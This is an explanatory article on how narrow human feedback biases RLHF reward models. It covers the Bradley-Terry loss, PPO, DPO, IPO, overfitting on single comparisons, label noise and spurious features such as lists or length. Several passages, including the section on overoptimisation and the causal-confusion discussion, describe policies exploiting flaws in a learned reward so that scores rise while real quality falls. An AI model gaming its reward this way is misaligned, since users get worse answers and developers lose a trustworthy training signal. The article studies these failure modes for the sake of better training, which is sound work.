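# How narrow human feedback biases a reward model and how policy optimisation amplifies the bias

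## How comparisons train a reward model and how PPO uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. After its initial training, a language model continues a prompt in the style of internet text, which is often not what the user wanted. Nobody has a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimise, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is much easier than writing a good answer from scratch. Developers therefore collect many of these choices, fit a second network to them, and train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

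The second network, the reward model, stands in for the raters who chose between answers, and what it learns depends on the comparisons they were given. If the prompts or answers were similar, or the raters were like-minded, the reward model can learn an incidental pattern, such as that raters prefer answers with bulleted lists. Training the language model against this reward model can then fill its answers with lists.

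The method took its familiar form at OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to many kinds of instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, producing InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned from those rankings. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and all the scores came from the reward model.

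### From a comparison to a score

In *Lecture 2* of a course on the method, Lambert gives a simple example of a comparison. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One sampled answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater picks the first, and the record of that choice is one training example.

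The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer now outputs a single number instead of the next word. It reads the prompt with each answer in turn and gives each a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Put the other way round, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Training minimises the loss

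−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

averaged over all the comparisons. Suppose the untrained network gives the good sky answer 0.2 and the vague one 0.5. The implied probability of the rater's actual choice is σ(−0.3), about 0.43, and the loss is 0.85. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the first score relative to the second. Once the good answer leads by 2 points the probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13, and the pressure to widen the lead has mostly gone.

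A predicted choice depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding the same constant to every answer's score on a prompt doesn't change the prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. The loss also doesn't include the rater's reasons, so a pick can mean that one answer was excellent, or that both were wrong and one was less so.

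Now take a set of comparisons in which the two answers are equally good except that one has a list, and suppose the list wins 80% of the time. Call the extra score for a list d. The average loss is

−0.8 ln σ(d) − 0.2 ln σ(−d)

and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.8. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(d) = 0.8, which gives d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39 points. That is the reward gap these comparisons teach. For a sense of its size: if contributions to the score simply add up, a list makes up for content so much weaker that raters would otherwise reject it four times in five.

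The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single hidden score lies behind everybody's choices. Lambert describes it as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

### One step of PPO

The language model in training is now the policy, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. It starts as a copy of the model that learned from example answers. A second copy stays frozen as the reference policy. Training then seeks the policy π that maximises

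E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy, and E the average over both. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and it is zero when the two agree. A larger β makes departures dearer and so means weaker optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model trained.

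The usual algorithm for training the policy against the reward model was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed on simulated robots and Atari games. In each step, the policy first samples answers to a batch of prompts. Suppose one answer contains a list and the reward model scores it 2.0. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write this answer, then with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, which reduces the reward to 1.93. Another network, the value model, predicts the reward the policy can expect on this prompt, say 1.2. Subtracting this prediction from 1.93 gives an advantage of 0.73. The update raises the answer's probability because it did better than expected, and would lower it if the advantage were negative.

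(Real implementations do this token by token, a token being a word or part of one. Each token bears its own share of the penalty, and the reward model's score arrives at the end.)

The "proximal" part is a limit on the update. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

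min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, the objective goes flat and there is nothing to gain from pushing it further on this batch. If an update has moved a token the wrong way, the minimum leaves the correction at full strength. On seven simulated robot tasks, with a random policy scored at 0 and the best run at 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

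Clipping limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version. After the update, the algorithm discards the batch, samples a new one and measures the next 20% limit from the updated policy, so many small updates can add up to a large change. Only the KL penalty compares the policy with its original starting point.

The 1.39 points for a list count like any other part of the score. If half of the policy's answers to a prompt contain lists and the answers are otherwise equal, the expected score is midway between the scores of the two kinds. Before any penalty, answers with lists have an advantage of about +0.69 and answers without them about −0.69, so the update shifts probability towards lists. When 90% of answers contain lists, the advantage of a list falls to 0.14 but is still positive. This can happen even if no rater ever compared answers to that prompt.

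### Other ways to use the comparisons

Best-of-n is the simplest use of a reward model. The language model draws n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change. If developers then fine-tune the model on these top-scoring answers, they call the procedure rejection sampling.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective to write an answer's score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, as β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the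 comparisons, without sampling answers during training. The information still comes from the same comparisons, so if lists win 80% of otherwise equal comparisons, DPO also makes the policy more likely to write lists.

Few developers now follow the 2022 recipe as written. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the changes. In 2024, Llama 3's developers used the reward model only to filter sampled answers, then applied DPO, and repeated this process for six rounds. The open Tülu 3 recipe, from the same year, followed DPO with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In 2025, DeepSeek R1 made this kind of reinforcement learning the main part of its training. At one stage of training several 2026 models, developers train separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other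 areas, then train one model to match the specialists' word-by-word probabilities on its own answers.

Developers increasingly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO drops the value model, samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses their average score as the expected score. It then divides each score's difference from that average by the spread of scores within the group. If the answers differ only in whether they contain a list, a reward gap of 0.01 therefore produces the same advantages as a gap of 1.39. Lambert adds that many developers training models to reason turn off the KL penalty. This is less worrying where the reward is a check on correctness, since raters' habits don't affect that reward.

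Training still uses learned preferences, though. According to Lambert, the last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combines verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Another language model now often replaces the human rater, but the leading developers don't publish their proportions of human and AI feedback.

### Four faults that look alike

Suppose a finished reward model gives lists 1.39 points more than they deserve. Researchers tend to call any such problem "overfitting". Stiennon and colleagues use the word in a caption for what happens to a policy after too much optimisation, while Lambert uses it both for training on data that are too narrow and for memorising examples. These faults arise at different stages, and fixing one may not fix another.

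The 1.39 points may be due to chance. If raters in general don't care about lists, ten comparisons will still favour lists by eight to two or more about one time in eighteen. A large network can respond to thousands of features, and some of them will match the raters' choices by chance. Learning these chance patterns when the reward model is trained is overfitting in the strict sense. It makes the model less accurate on new comparisons from the same source than on the training comparisons, and more comparisons of the same kind reduce it. To limit overfitting, developers usually train reward models for a single pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that even one pass caused overfitting when they scattered the many comparisons from each ranking through the dataset.

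Or the raters may really have preferred lists four to one on the prompts they saw, because nearly all of those prompts asked for step-by-step instructions. The reward model then scores lists correctly for recipes but too highly for letters of condolence. This coverage error arises when developers choose the prompts and sample the answers, before any judging, and more comparisons from the same pool will only confirm it. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that their reward model had seen "a relatively narrow distribution of summaries".

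A third possibility is that the prompts were varied enough, but the raters share a liking for lists that other people lack. The bias then comes from the raters' judgments, and the reward model predicts their preferences correctly. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI project in which the raters favoured summaries that copied passages from the original. The trained model learned to produce such summaries, which the raters considered good and the researchers considered fairly poor. Ouyang and colleagues tested for something like this by dividing their contractors into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for the groups used in training and 69.6% for the group left out. The small difference suggests that individual quirks had little effect, but it can't rule out a taste common to the whole team, because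 every group would have had it.

Telling these faults apart takes care even with good data. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then looked at the edits that also shortened them. Human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A shared taste for length can't explain all of that gap, because people judging such edits leaned towards length much less than the reward model did. The experiment doesn't show whether the rest came from too few comparisons or too narrow a range of summaries.

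Overoptimisation happens while the policy is being trained. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the same reward model, using progressively smaller values of β so that each policy optimised the reward harder, and asked people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. They saw the same decline when they optimised ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts words shared with a reference summary. Overfitting can't explain that decline, because ROUGE isn't fitted to any comparisons, so optimising an imperfect measure hard enough is sufficient to cause it.

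The other three faults also make a learned reward imperfect, as do further problems such as a network too small to represent what raters want. Increasing β or stopping training earlier limits how far a policy exploits these faults but does not change the 1.39 points. Lambert considers it still an open research question which kind of error causes which bad behaviour in a finished model.

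## How a reward model overfits a finite set of comparisons

Raters disagree even when they share no bias. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed on the better one 72.6% of the time. If a fraction p of raters prefer A to B, two raters chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For this to average 72.6%, the majority's share can't average more than about 84%. So a reward model that always scored the majority's favourite higher would match an individual rater's pick at most about 84% of the time. If it does better than that on a large set of training comparisons, it has memorised particular picks, including some that most raters would have made the other way.

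### One ranking, many comparisons

InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which is quicker than judging every pair separately. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36.

The 36 comparisons from ranking nine answers contain much less information than 36 independent ones. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so that third comparison adds nothing. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, whereas 36 independent choices have about 69 billion possible outcomes. The comparisons also share a prompt and a rater, so a rater who misreads the prompt can get all 36 wrong.

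Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, as if they were unrelated. Each answer in a ranking of nine then appeared in eight comparisons, so training could update the network on the same text eight times in a single pass. The reward model overfitted before the pass was over. They already knew that a second pass through the data harmed the model, and shuffling caused the same kind of repetition within the first pass.

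To fix this, they treated all the comparisons from one prompt as a single element of a training batch. The network scored each of the nine answers once, and the average of the 36 losses calculated from those scores went into one update. Each prompt then counted as one example instead of 36 that all pushed the network to recognise the same nine texts. Lambert points out that the averaging also stops prompts with many ranked answers from dominating the loss. Accuracy and loss on validation comparisons improved a great deal, and training needed less computation.

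Even with grouping, several passes over the training data quickly made the reward model worse on validation data, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to the final model. Each pair of answers still had only one verdict, and the Bradley-Terry loss handles single verdicts badly.

### One win in one trial

Suppose A beat B in their only comparison, and let d be A's score minus B's. The loss is −ln σ(d), which is 0.69 when d is 0, 0.13 when d is 2, 0.007 when d is 5 and 0.00005 when d is 10. The loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite value of d is best, and maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, pushes d towards infinity.

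If A won 8 trials out of 10, the average loss is lowest at a difference of 1.39, as with the earlier lists, and equals 0.50 there. Widening the difference to 5 doubles the average loss to 1.01, because each of A's two defeats now has a loss of about 5. The defeats keep the difference from growing, but a single trial can't contain both a win and a defeat.

If 80% of raters prefer A, the correct reward difference is 1.39. With one trial, the estimate is plus infinity four times in five and minus infinity otherwise. Ten trials are much better, but A still wins all ten about 11% of the time, which again gives an estimate of plus infinity.

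Developers rarely collect even ten labels per pair, and most public datasets have only one. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculated that estimating how raters split on a pair to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes 62 labels if the split is 80 to 20 and 97 if it is even.

A reward model can still learn sensible scores from such data because it doesn't treat every pair separately. A single choice shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with fruit: someone may choose apples over oranges and bananas over grapes without revealing which preference is stronger. The model has to infer strength by generalising across comparisons. If thousands of pairs compare a response that contains a list with one that doesn't,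 the results act as repeated trials, and the score for a list settles near the right value. But when a feature such as an odd phrase or a person's name occurs in only one or two pairs, a large network can lower its loss by attaching a score to it, and there are no other comparisons to correct that score.

For a pair compared once, the score difference depends largely on when the developer stops training. If a single difference d starts at zero and training moves it at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, d passes 1.39 after 4.4 units of time and reaches 5 only after 152.

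*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reduces the problem to three possible answers, the first with a true score of 1 and the other two with 0. Raters compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third answer has a 0.27 probability of winning that single comparison, and if it wins, its fitted score goes to infinity. A policy trained on those scores without any constraint will then give the third answer every time, even though its true score is 0.

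They also proved that a bigger dataset isn't enough by itself. For any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-answer problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted scores have an expected loss on new comparisons that exceeds the best possible by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof makes the third answer rarer as the dataset grows, so it is still compared only about once. If the mix of comparisons stays fixed as the dataset grows, the scores do converge on the truth. Preference data for language models are probably more like the first case, since every new prompt brings answers that nobody has compared before.

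### Stopping after one pass

Zhu and colleagues show why the usual single pass works in their simple setting. If all scores start equal and training takes one step, each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its defeats. The first answer should have about 731 wins and 269 defeats, for a net of +462. The second has about −462 and the third has +1 or −1, so the first answer scores highest whether the third won or lost its only comparison.

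But the ranking of the other two is wrong. They are equally bad, yet the second scores far lower because raters compared it a thousand times. With early stopping, the score reflects how much evidence there is about an answer as well as how good the answer is. This limits the effect of rare accidents, but it does little against a pattern that runs through the whole dataset, because that pattern appears in the winning answer in thousands of comparisons.

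Recent results differ on whether training a reward model for more than one epoch, or pass through the data, harms it. *Command A* (2025), which describes an enterprise language model, reports one of the worst cases, a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch". The developers therefore trained in two stages on different comparisons, first about 4 million of lower quality and then 350,000 of higher quality. By contrast, *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a test for reward models, lists several recent projects that got strong results from two or more epochs, and its developers tried one, two and three. The number of epochs is only a rough measure of training, because how far each epoch drives the scores depends on the learning rate, the size of the network and how often similar comparisons recur, all of which differed between these projects.

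Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation directly on two datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community Alignment (137,000). They drew 25 overlapping subsets from each dataset and trained a reward model of about a billion parameters on each subset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. They measured memorisation of a pair as the difference in how well the models trained with and without it predicted the rater's choice.

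Validation results were best after one pass through the training data. The researchers deliberately trained for three passes to make memorisation more visible. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, as one would expect if the network had memorised comparisons from earlier passes. Most pairs needed little memorising because the models predicted them well without it.

The more strongly a rater preferred one answer, the better the models did on that pair after training on it, but the strength of the preference made little difference when the pair was left out of training. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful, since a good reward model would generalise to the easy pairs and memorise the close ones. The loss encourages this pattern because widening a reward difference that already favours the preferred answer always lowers the loss a little. On PRISM, their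 loss also included the rater's stated margin, which may explain some of the effect, but the pattern held on Community Alignment, where the loss didn't include a margin.

### Softer labels and bounded objectives

Another remedy is label smoothing, which treats each win as less than certain. If every winner gets a label of 0.9 instead of 1, the best-fitting reward difference for one win in one trial falls from infinity to ln 9, or 2.20. For 8 wins in 10, it falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Uniform smoothing therefore limits the overfitting, but the pair with a single trial still gets the larger difference. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary defeat to each record would correct the order, giving differences of 0.69 and 1.10, because imaginary trials matter less as real ones accumulate.

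Iterative data smoothing is meant to do something similar without counting trials. After each pass, the algorithm replaces every label with a mixture of the old label and the reward model's own prediction. Zhu and colleagues gave the prediction a weight of 0.7 in their experiments with neural networks. If the model predicts a probability of 0.6 that the recorded winner wins, the label drops from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the score difference that best fits the label is now 0.94. Scores based on many comparisons reach sensible values before their labels have moved much. When there are few comparisons, the labels drift towards 0.5 first, so the scores stay close together.

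To test this, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters to relabel Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They then trained smaller reward models on the new labels. With ordinary training, these models began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, while with smoothing their loss on new comparisons kept falling. They then ran PPO against the best reward model from each method. The policy's score from the 6-billion-parameter model eventually fell when the reward model had ordinary training, but kept rising when it was trained with smoothing.

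The simulated rater followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the experiment tests whether the method protects against chance variation in the labels, not against a taste that raters share. The method also has to be stopped at the right time, because if it ran indefinitely it would move every label to 0.5 and erase every preference. The paper calls the weakness of the loss the root cause of overoptimisation, but the earlier ROUGE result shows that it can't be the only cause.

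DPO is more vulnerable to unlimited reward differences because it has no separate reward model whose training developers can stop early. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by exp(d/β), where d is the reward difference. With β at 1, a difference of 1.39 multiplies the odds by 4. A true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a handful of trials, and the fitted difference is then infinite. An infinite difference gives B a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

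Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), rewards an answer's probability of winning instead of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward is bounded. For a prompt with only two possible answers, sampled equally often, and with β still at 1, one win in one trial now multiplies the odds by 1.65, and 8 wins in 10 multiply them by 1.35. The penalty again limits how far the policy shifts, though the single trial still has the larger effect.

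IPO protects against overfitting with a squared loss, which penalises a policy for overshooting its target as well as for falling short (*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, 2024). However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls only the ratio of the two compared answers' probabilities, so both answers can become less likely while the policy shifts towards answers that nobody compared.

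### Noisy labels

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in common public datasets anywhere from very low to nearly 50%, where labels are close to random. Some of this is honest disagreement, since there is often no correct answer.

Random labelling errors are fairly harmless when there are many similar comparisons. If 80% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped at random, A wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. The fitted reward difference shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75 but still favours A. If a pair is compared only once, a flipped label reverses the fitted preference.

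*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports training reward models for five passes on deliberately corrupted labels. Models trained on clean labels averaged 0.843 on RewardBench, an earlier test of reward models. Systematic shifts in the labels left the average between 0.808 and 0.846. Random noise lowered it more, but gradually, to 0.532 when every label was random. Real errors are less evenly spread, because they are more common on ambiguous prompts, so ordinary data may be a harder test.

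Developers can also discard doubtful comparisons. Lin and colleagues compared the loss from a single label with the loss from the true split of preferences, and found the gap smallest when preferences are uniformly strong. They therefore trained a first reward model, used it to score both responses in every pair, and discarded pairs whose scores were close. To check this method, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the widest score differences, but less than half the time in the fifth with the narrowest. They report that, on three open language models, training on the filtered data produced better reward models, which led to better policies.

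The filter relies on a model trained on the same labels it is filtering, which is a weakness. It uses only the size of the difference, so it keeps a pair even when the first model confidently contradicts the label. It also keeps pairs that the first model separates by some incidental feature, and discards close comparisons from which a reward model might learn finer distinctions.

### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

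Developers usually check for overfitting by measuring how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher in held-out comparisons. This accuracy ignores the size of the difference, so a difference of 1.39 counts the same as a difference of 10, but PPO responds to the size. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiment on Reddit summaries, ordinary training barely reduced test accuracy, yet the resulting policies were clearly worse than those trained with smoothing. The loss on held-out comparisons is more informative because it penalises confident mistakes.

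Neither measure reveals much about how the reward model performs on prompts that are rare in the data. Suppose 99% of the prompts ask for recipes, where lists win 80% of otherwise equal comparisons, and 1% ask for letters of condolence, where lists lose 80%. A reward model that always favours lists is right 80% of the time on recipes and 20% of the time on condolences. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source is 79.4%, against 80% for a perfect reward model. If the policy later gets mostly requests for letters of condolence, the reward model will usually be wrong.

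*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it does so on the optimised policy's answers. Those answers can differ from anything in the held-out set, even when the prompts are the same, because training has changed the policy. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes generalisation to new prompts, answers and policies as the central obstacle in reward modelling.

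How developers divide the data also matters. Ouyang and colleagues separated training and validation prompts by customer, which keeps one customer's similar requests from appearing in both sets but doesn't separate the raters or the models that wrote the answers. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of their reward models' performance was which model had written the answer. A reward model that has learned to recognise a popular model's style will do well on held-out answers from that model. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole language models, and point to *RewardBench 2*, where scores fell markedly after its developers removed test prompts that resembled common training data.

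## How similar prompts and answers teach the wrong reason for a preference

A comparison records which answer won but not why. If the winning answers differ from the losing ones in two ways at once, the reward model gets no information about which difference mattered to the raters. This would still be true with unlimited comparisons of this kind and no chance errors.

Suppose every prompt in a dataset asks for help with a technical fault, such as a router that keeps dropping its connection. In each pair, one answer gives the correct fix as a numbered list and the other gives a wrong fix in prose. The correct list wins 80% of the time. Suppose too that the reward model has only two features to work with:

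r = a · correct + b · list

Each feature equals 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't, so the correct list scores a + b and the wrong prose scores 0. As before, training on an 80% win rate produces a gap of ln 4, or 1.39 points, so a + b = 1.39. The comparisons determine only this sum, so raters who care only about correctness (a = 1.39, b = 0) would produce the same data as raters who care only about lists (a = 0, b = 1.39) or raters who dislike lists but care strongly about correctness (a = 2.39, b = −1).

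The training procedure determines which of these solutions the model learns. The slope of the loss is σ(a + b) − 0.8 with respect to both a and b. If both start at zero, gradient descent therefore raises them equally until each reaches half of 1.39. A list alone then earns 0.69 points.

Suppose the same reward model scores two equally good letters of condolence that differ only in that one uses a numbered list. The letter with the list scores 0.69 higher, and σ(0.69) is two thirds, so the model predicts that raters will prefer it two times in three, even though no rater ever judged a letter of condolence. The model also fails to rank a correct answer above a wrong one on some troubleshooting prompts, because a correct answer in prose and a wrong answer in a list both score 0.69.

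More comparisons of the same kind make the estimate of a + b more precise, but they don't determine how the sum is split between a and b. With n comparisons, the standard error of the estimate of a + b is about 2.5/√n, which is 0.25 for 100 comparisons and 0.025 for 10,000. Held-out comparisons from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the reward model would still get 80% of them right, which is the best possible accuracy.

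The even split depends on both features having the same scale inside the network. Suppose the internal signal for a list is three times as large as the signal for correctness. The list's weight then grows three times as fast, and each unit of that weight adds three times as much to the score, so the list earns nine times as much reward as correctness, 1.25 points against 0.14. A wrong answer in a list would beat a correct one in prose by 1.11 points. Real networks may well favour lists in this way, since a numbered list is obvious from its formatting, while checking a fix takes technical knowledge.

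Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived a general formula for how training on one prompt changes scores on another. Let h(x, y) be the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer, a long list of numbers that the final layer turns into a score. One training step on a comparison between a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻ changes the score of any other prompt x′ and answer y′ by approximately

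η · g · ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

Here η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong choice. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large and positive when two vectors point in similar directions. In the troubleshooting example, the winner and loser differ by one unit of correctness and one of lists, so each step raises the score of every list, whatever the prompt. The formula assumes that training changes only the final layer, but its predictions matched the results when Razin and colleagues trained whole networks.

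### When two features usually go together

Real datasets are less extreme than this, but many features still occur together. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* gives a familiar example: people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive answers, which are also longer. Researchers call mistaking an accompanying feature for the reason behind a preference causal confusion or reward misidentification. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this mistake systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* and found that irrelevant features and noisy preferences both made it worse. When they optimised a misidentified reward, the policy moved away from the situations in the training data and into ones where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

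To separate the effects of two features, a dataset needs examples of every combination. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) borrow this condition from causal inference, where statisticians call it positivity. The troubleshooting data violate it because they contain no correct answers in prose and no wrong answers in lists. A modest number of pairs that differ only in whether the answer uses a list would be enough to determine b. Some combinations are naturally scarce, though, such as answers that are both complete and succinct, because a complete answer usually takes some elaboration.

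Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of a strong but imperfect correlation. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates each answer from 0 to 5 on truthfulness and on following instructions. They generated the preferences from a formula that weighted truthfulness ¼ and instruction-following ¾, and didn't show the ratings to the reward model. They built training sets that differed in how the two ratings were correlated, and tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set and on pairs with a negative correlation.

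| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy falls by nearly seven points on pairs that break the correlation, but a developer who tested only on similar data would see a fall of less than two points. The third row is close to ordinary practice, because the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. Unlike in the troubleshooting example, more data can eventually solve the problem here, because even a correlation of 0.9 leaves some exceptions for the model to learn from.

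The type of prompt can also correlate with the rater's criterion. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour jargon for everybody. Similarly, in Anthropic's public comparisons, raters judged responses to requests for help on helpfulness and responses to attempts to elicit harmful answers on harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version to which other researchers had added synthetic labels, so that every pair was labelled for both criteria. They gave each reward model the criterion to apply, then tested it on combinations of prompt type and criterion missing from its training data, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to harmful prompts.

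When prompt type and objective always matched in training, accuracy on the combinations missing from training was just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was this low even for a design with a separate output for each objective and for another trained to discard information about prompt type. Both designs helped considerably once the training data included some mismatched cases.

Similar answers can also teach a reward model the wrong reason for a preference. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answer was always one of four sentences expressing agreement, and the rejected answer was one of four expressing disagreement. When they replaced these sentences with paraphrases, reward models with a separate scoring layer still ranked every pair correctly. Models that used DPO's implicit reward,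 which is computed from the policy's own probabilities, ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. These models had learned to prefer particular words rather than agreement. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning, because the two are alternatives for the same position in the text.

The difference was smaller on realistic data. Models with a separate scoring layer usually did better on paraphrased or translated answers, but implicit reward models did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

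Developers who construct comparisons can accidentally introduce a correlation. An easy way to make a losing answer is to insert an error into a good one, but ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that handles images and text, warns that the reward model tends to learn the pattern of the edits. ByteDance's developers instead sampled several answers to questions with known solutions. They ranked correct answers in the requested format first, wrong answers in that format second, and wrong answers in the wrong format last. The first two ranks differ only in correctness and the last two only in format, so comparing adjacent ranks separates the two features, which are mixed together in the troubleshooting data.

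### How a reward model can ignore the prompt

A reward model receives the prompt along with the answer, so it could learn that lists suit answers about router faults but not condolence messages. The Bradley-Terry loss does little to teach it this, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, and anything the prompt adds equally to both cancels out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the prompt therefore matters only when it changes how much some property of the answer is worth. Brevity, for instance, is worth more in a summary than in creative writing.

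Suppose the troubleshooting model gets a third feature, worth c points, that equals 1 only when a list answers a technical question. The comparisons now determine only the sum a + b + c = 1.39, and gradient descent from zero gives each feature 0.46 points. Assigning all the points for lists to the new feature would fit the comparisons equally well and do no harm on other prompts. But the general list feature is active in exactly the same training examples as the new one, so both grow. A list therefore still adds 0.46 points to a letter of condolence, and the model predicts that raters will prefer the letter with the list to the same letter without it 61% of the time. Separating b from c would require prompts for which lists are a bad idea.

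Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested how much the prompt matters to a real reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B. They calculated the reward gap between pairs of answers from two of its training datasets, first with the original prompt and then with other prompts drawn at random from the dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values. Even the two-feature troubleshooting model would depend more on the prompt. A correct fix for a router won't fix a printer, so with the wrong prompt that model's reward gap would fall from 1.39 to the 0.69 that comes from the list.

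Some of the gap should remain after such a swap. A coherent answer is better than a garbled one whatever the question, and there may be no right choice between two irrelevant answers. But a gap that hardly changes on average suggests that the model's scores depend mainly on the text of the answers. Mao and colleagues explain that training permits this because the same two answers rarely appear under different prompts. The network can lower its loss by widening the reward gap for every pair without using the prompts.

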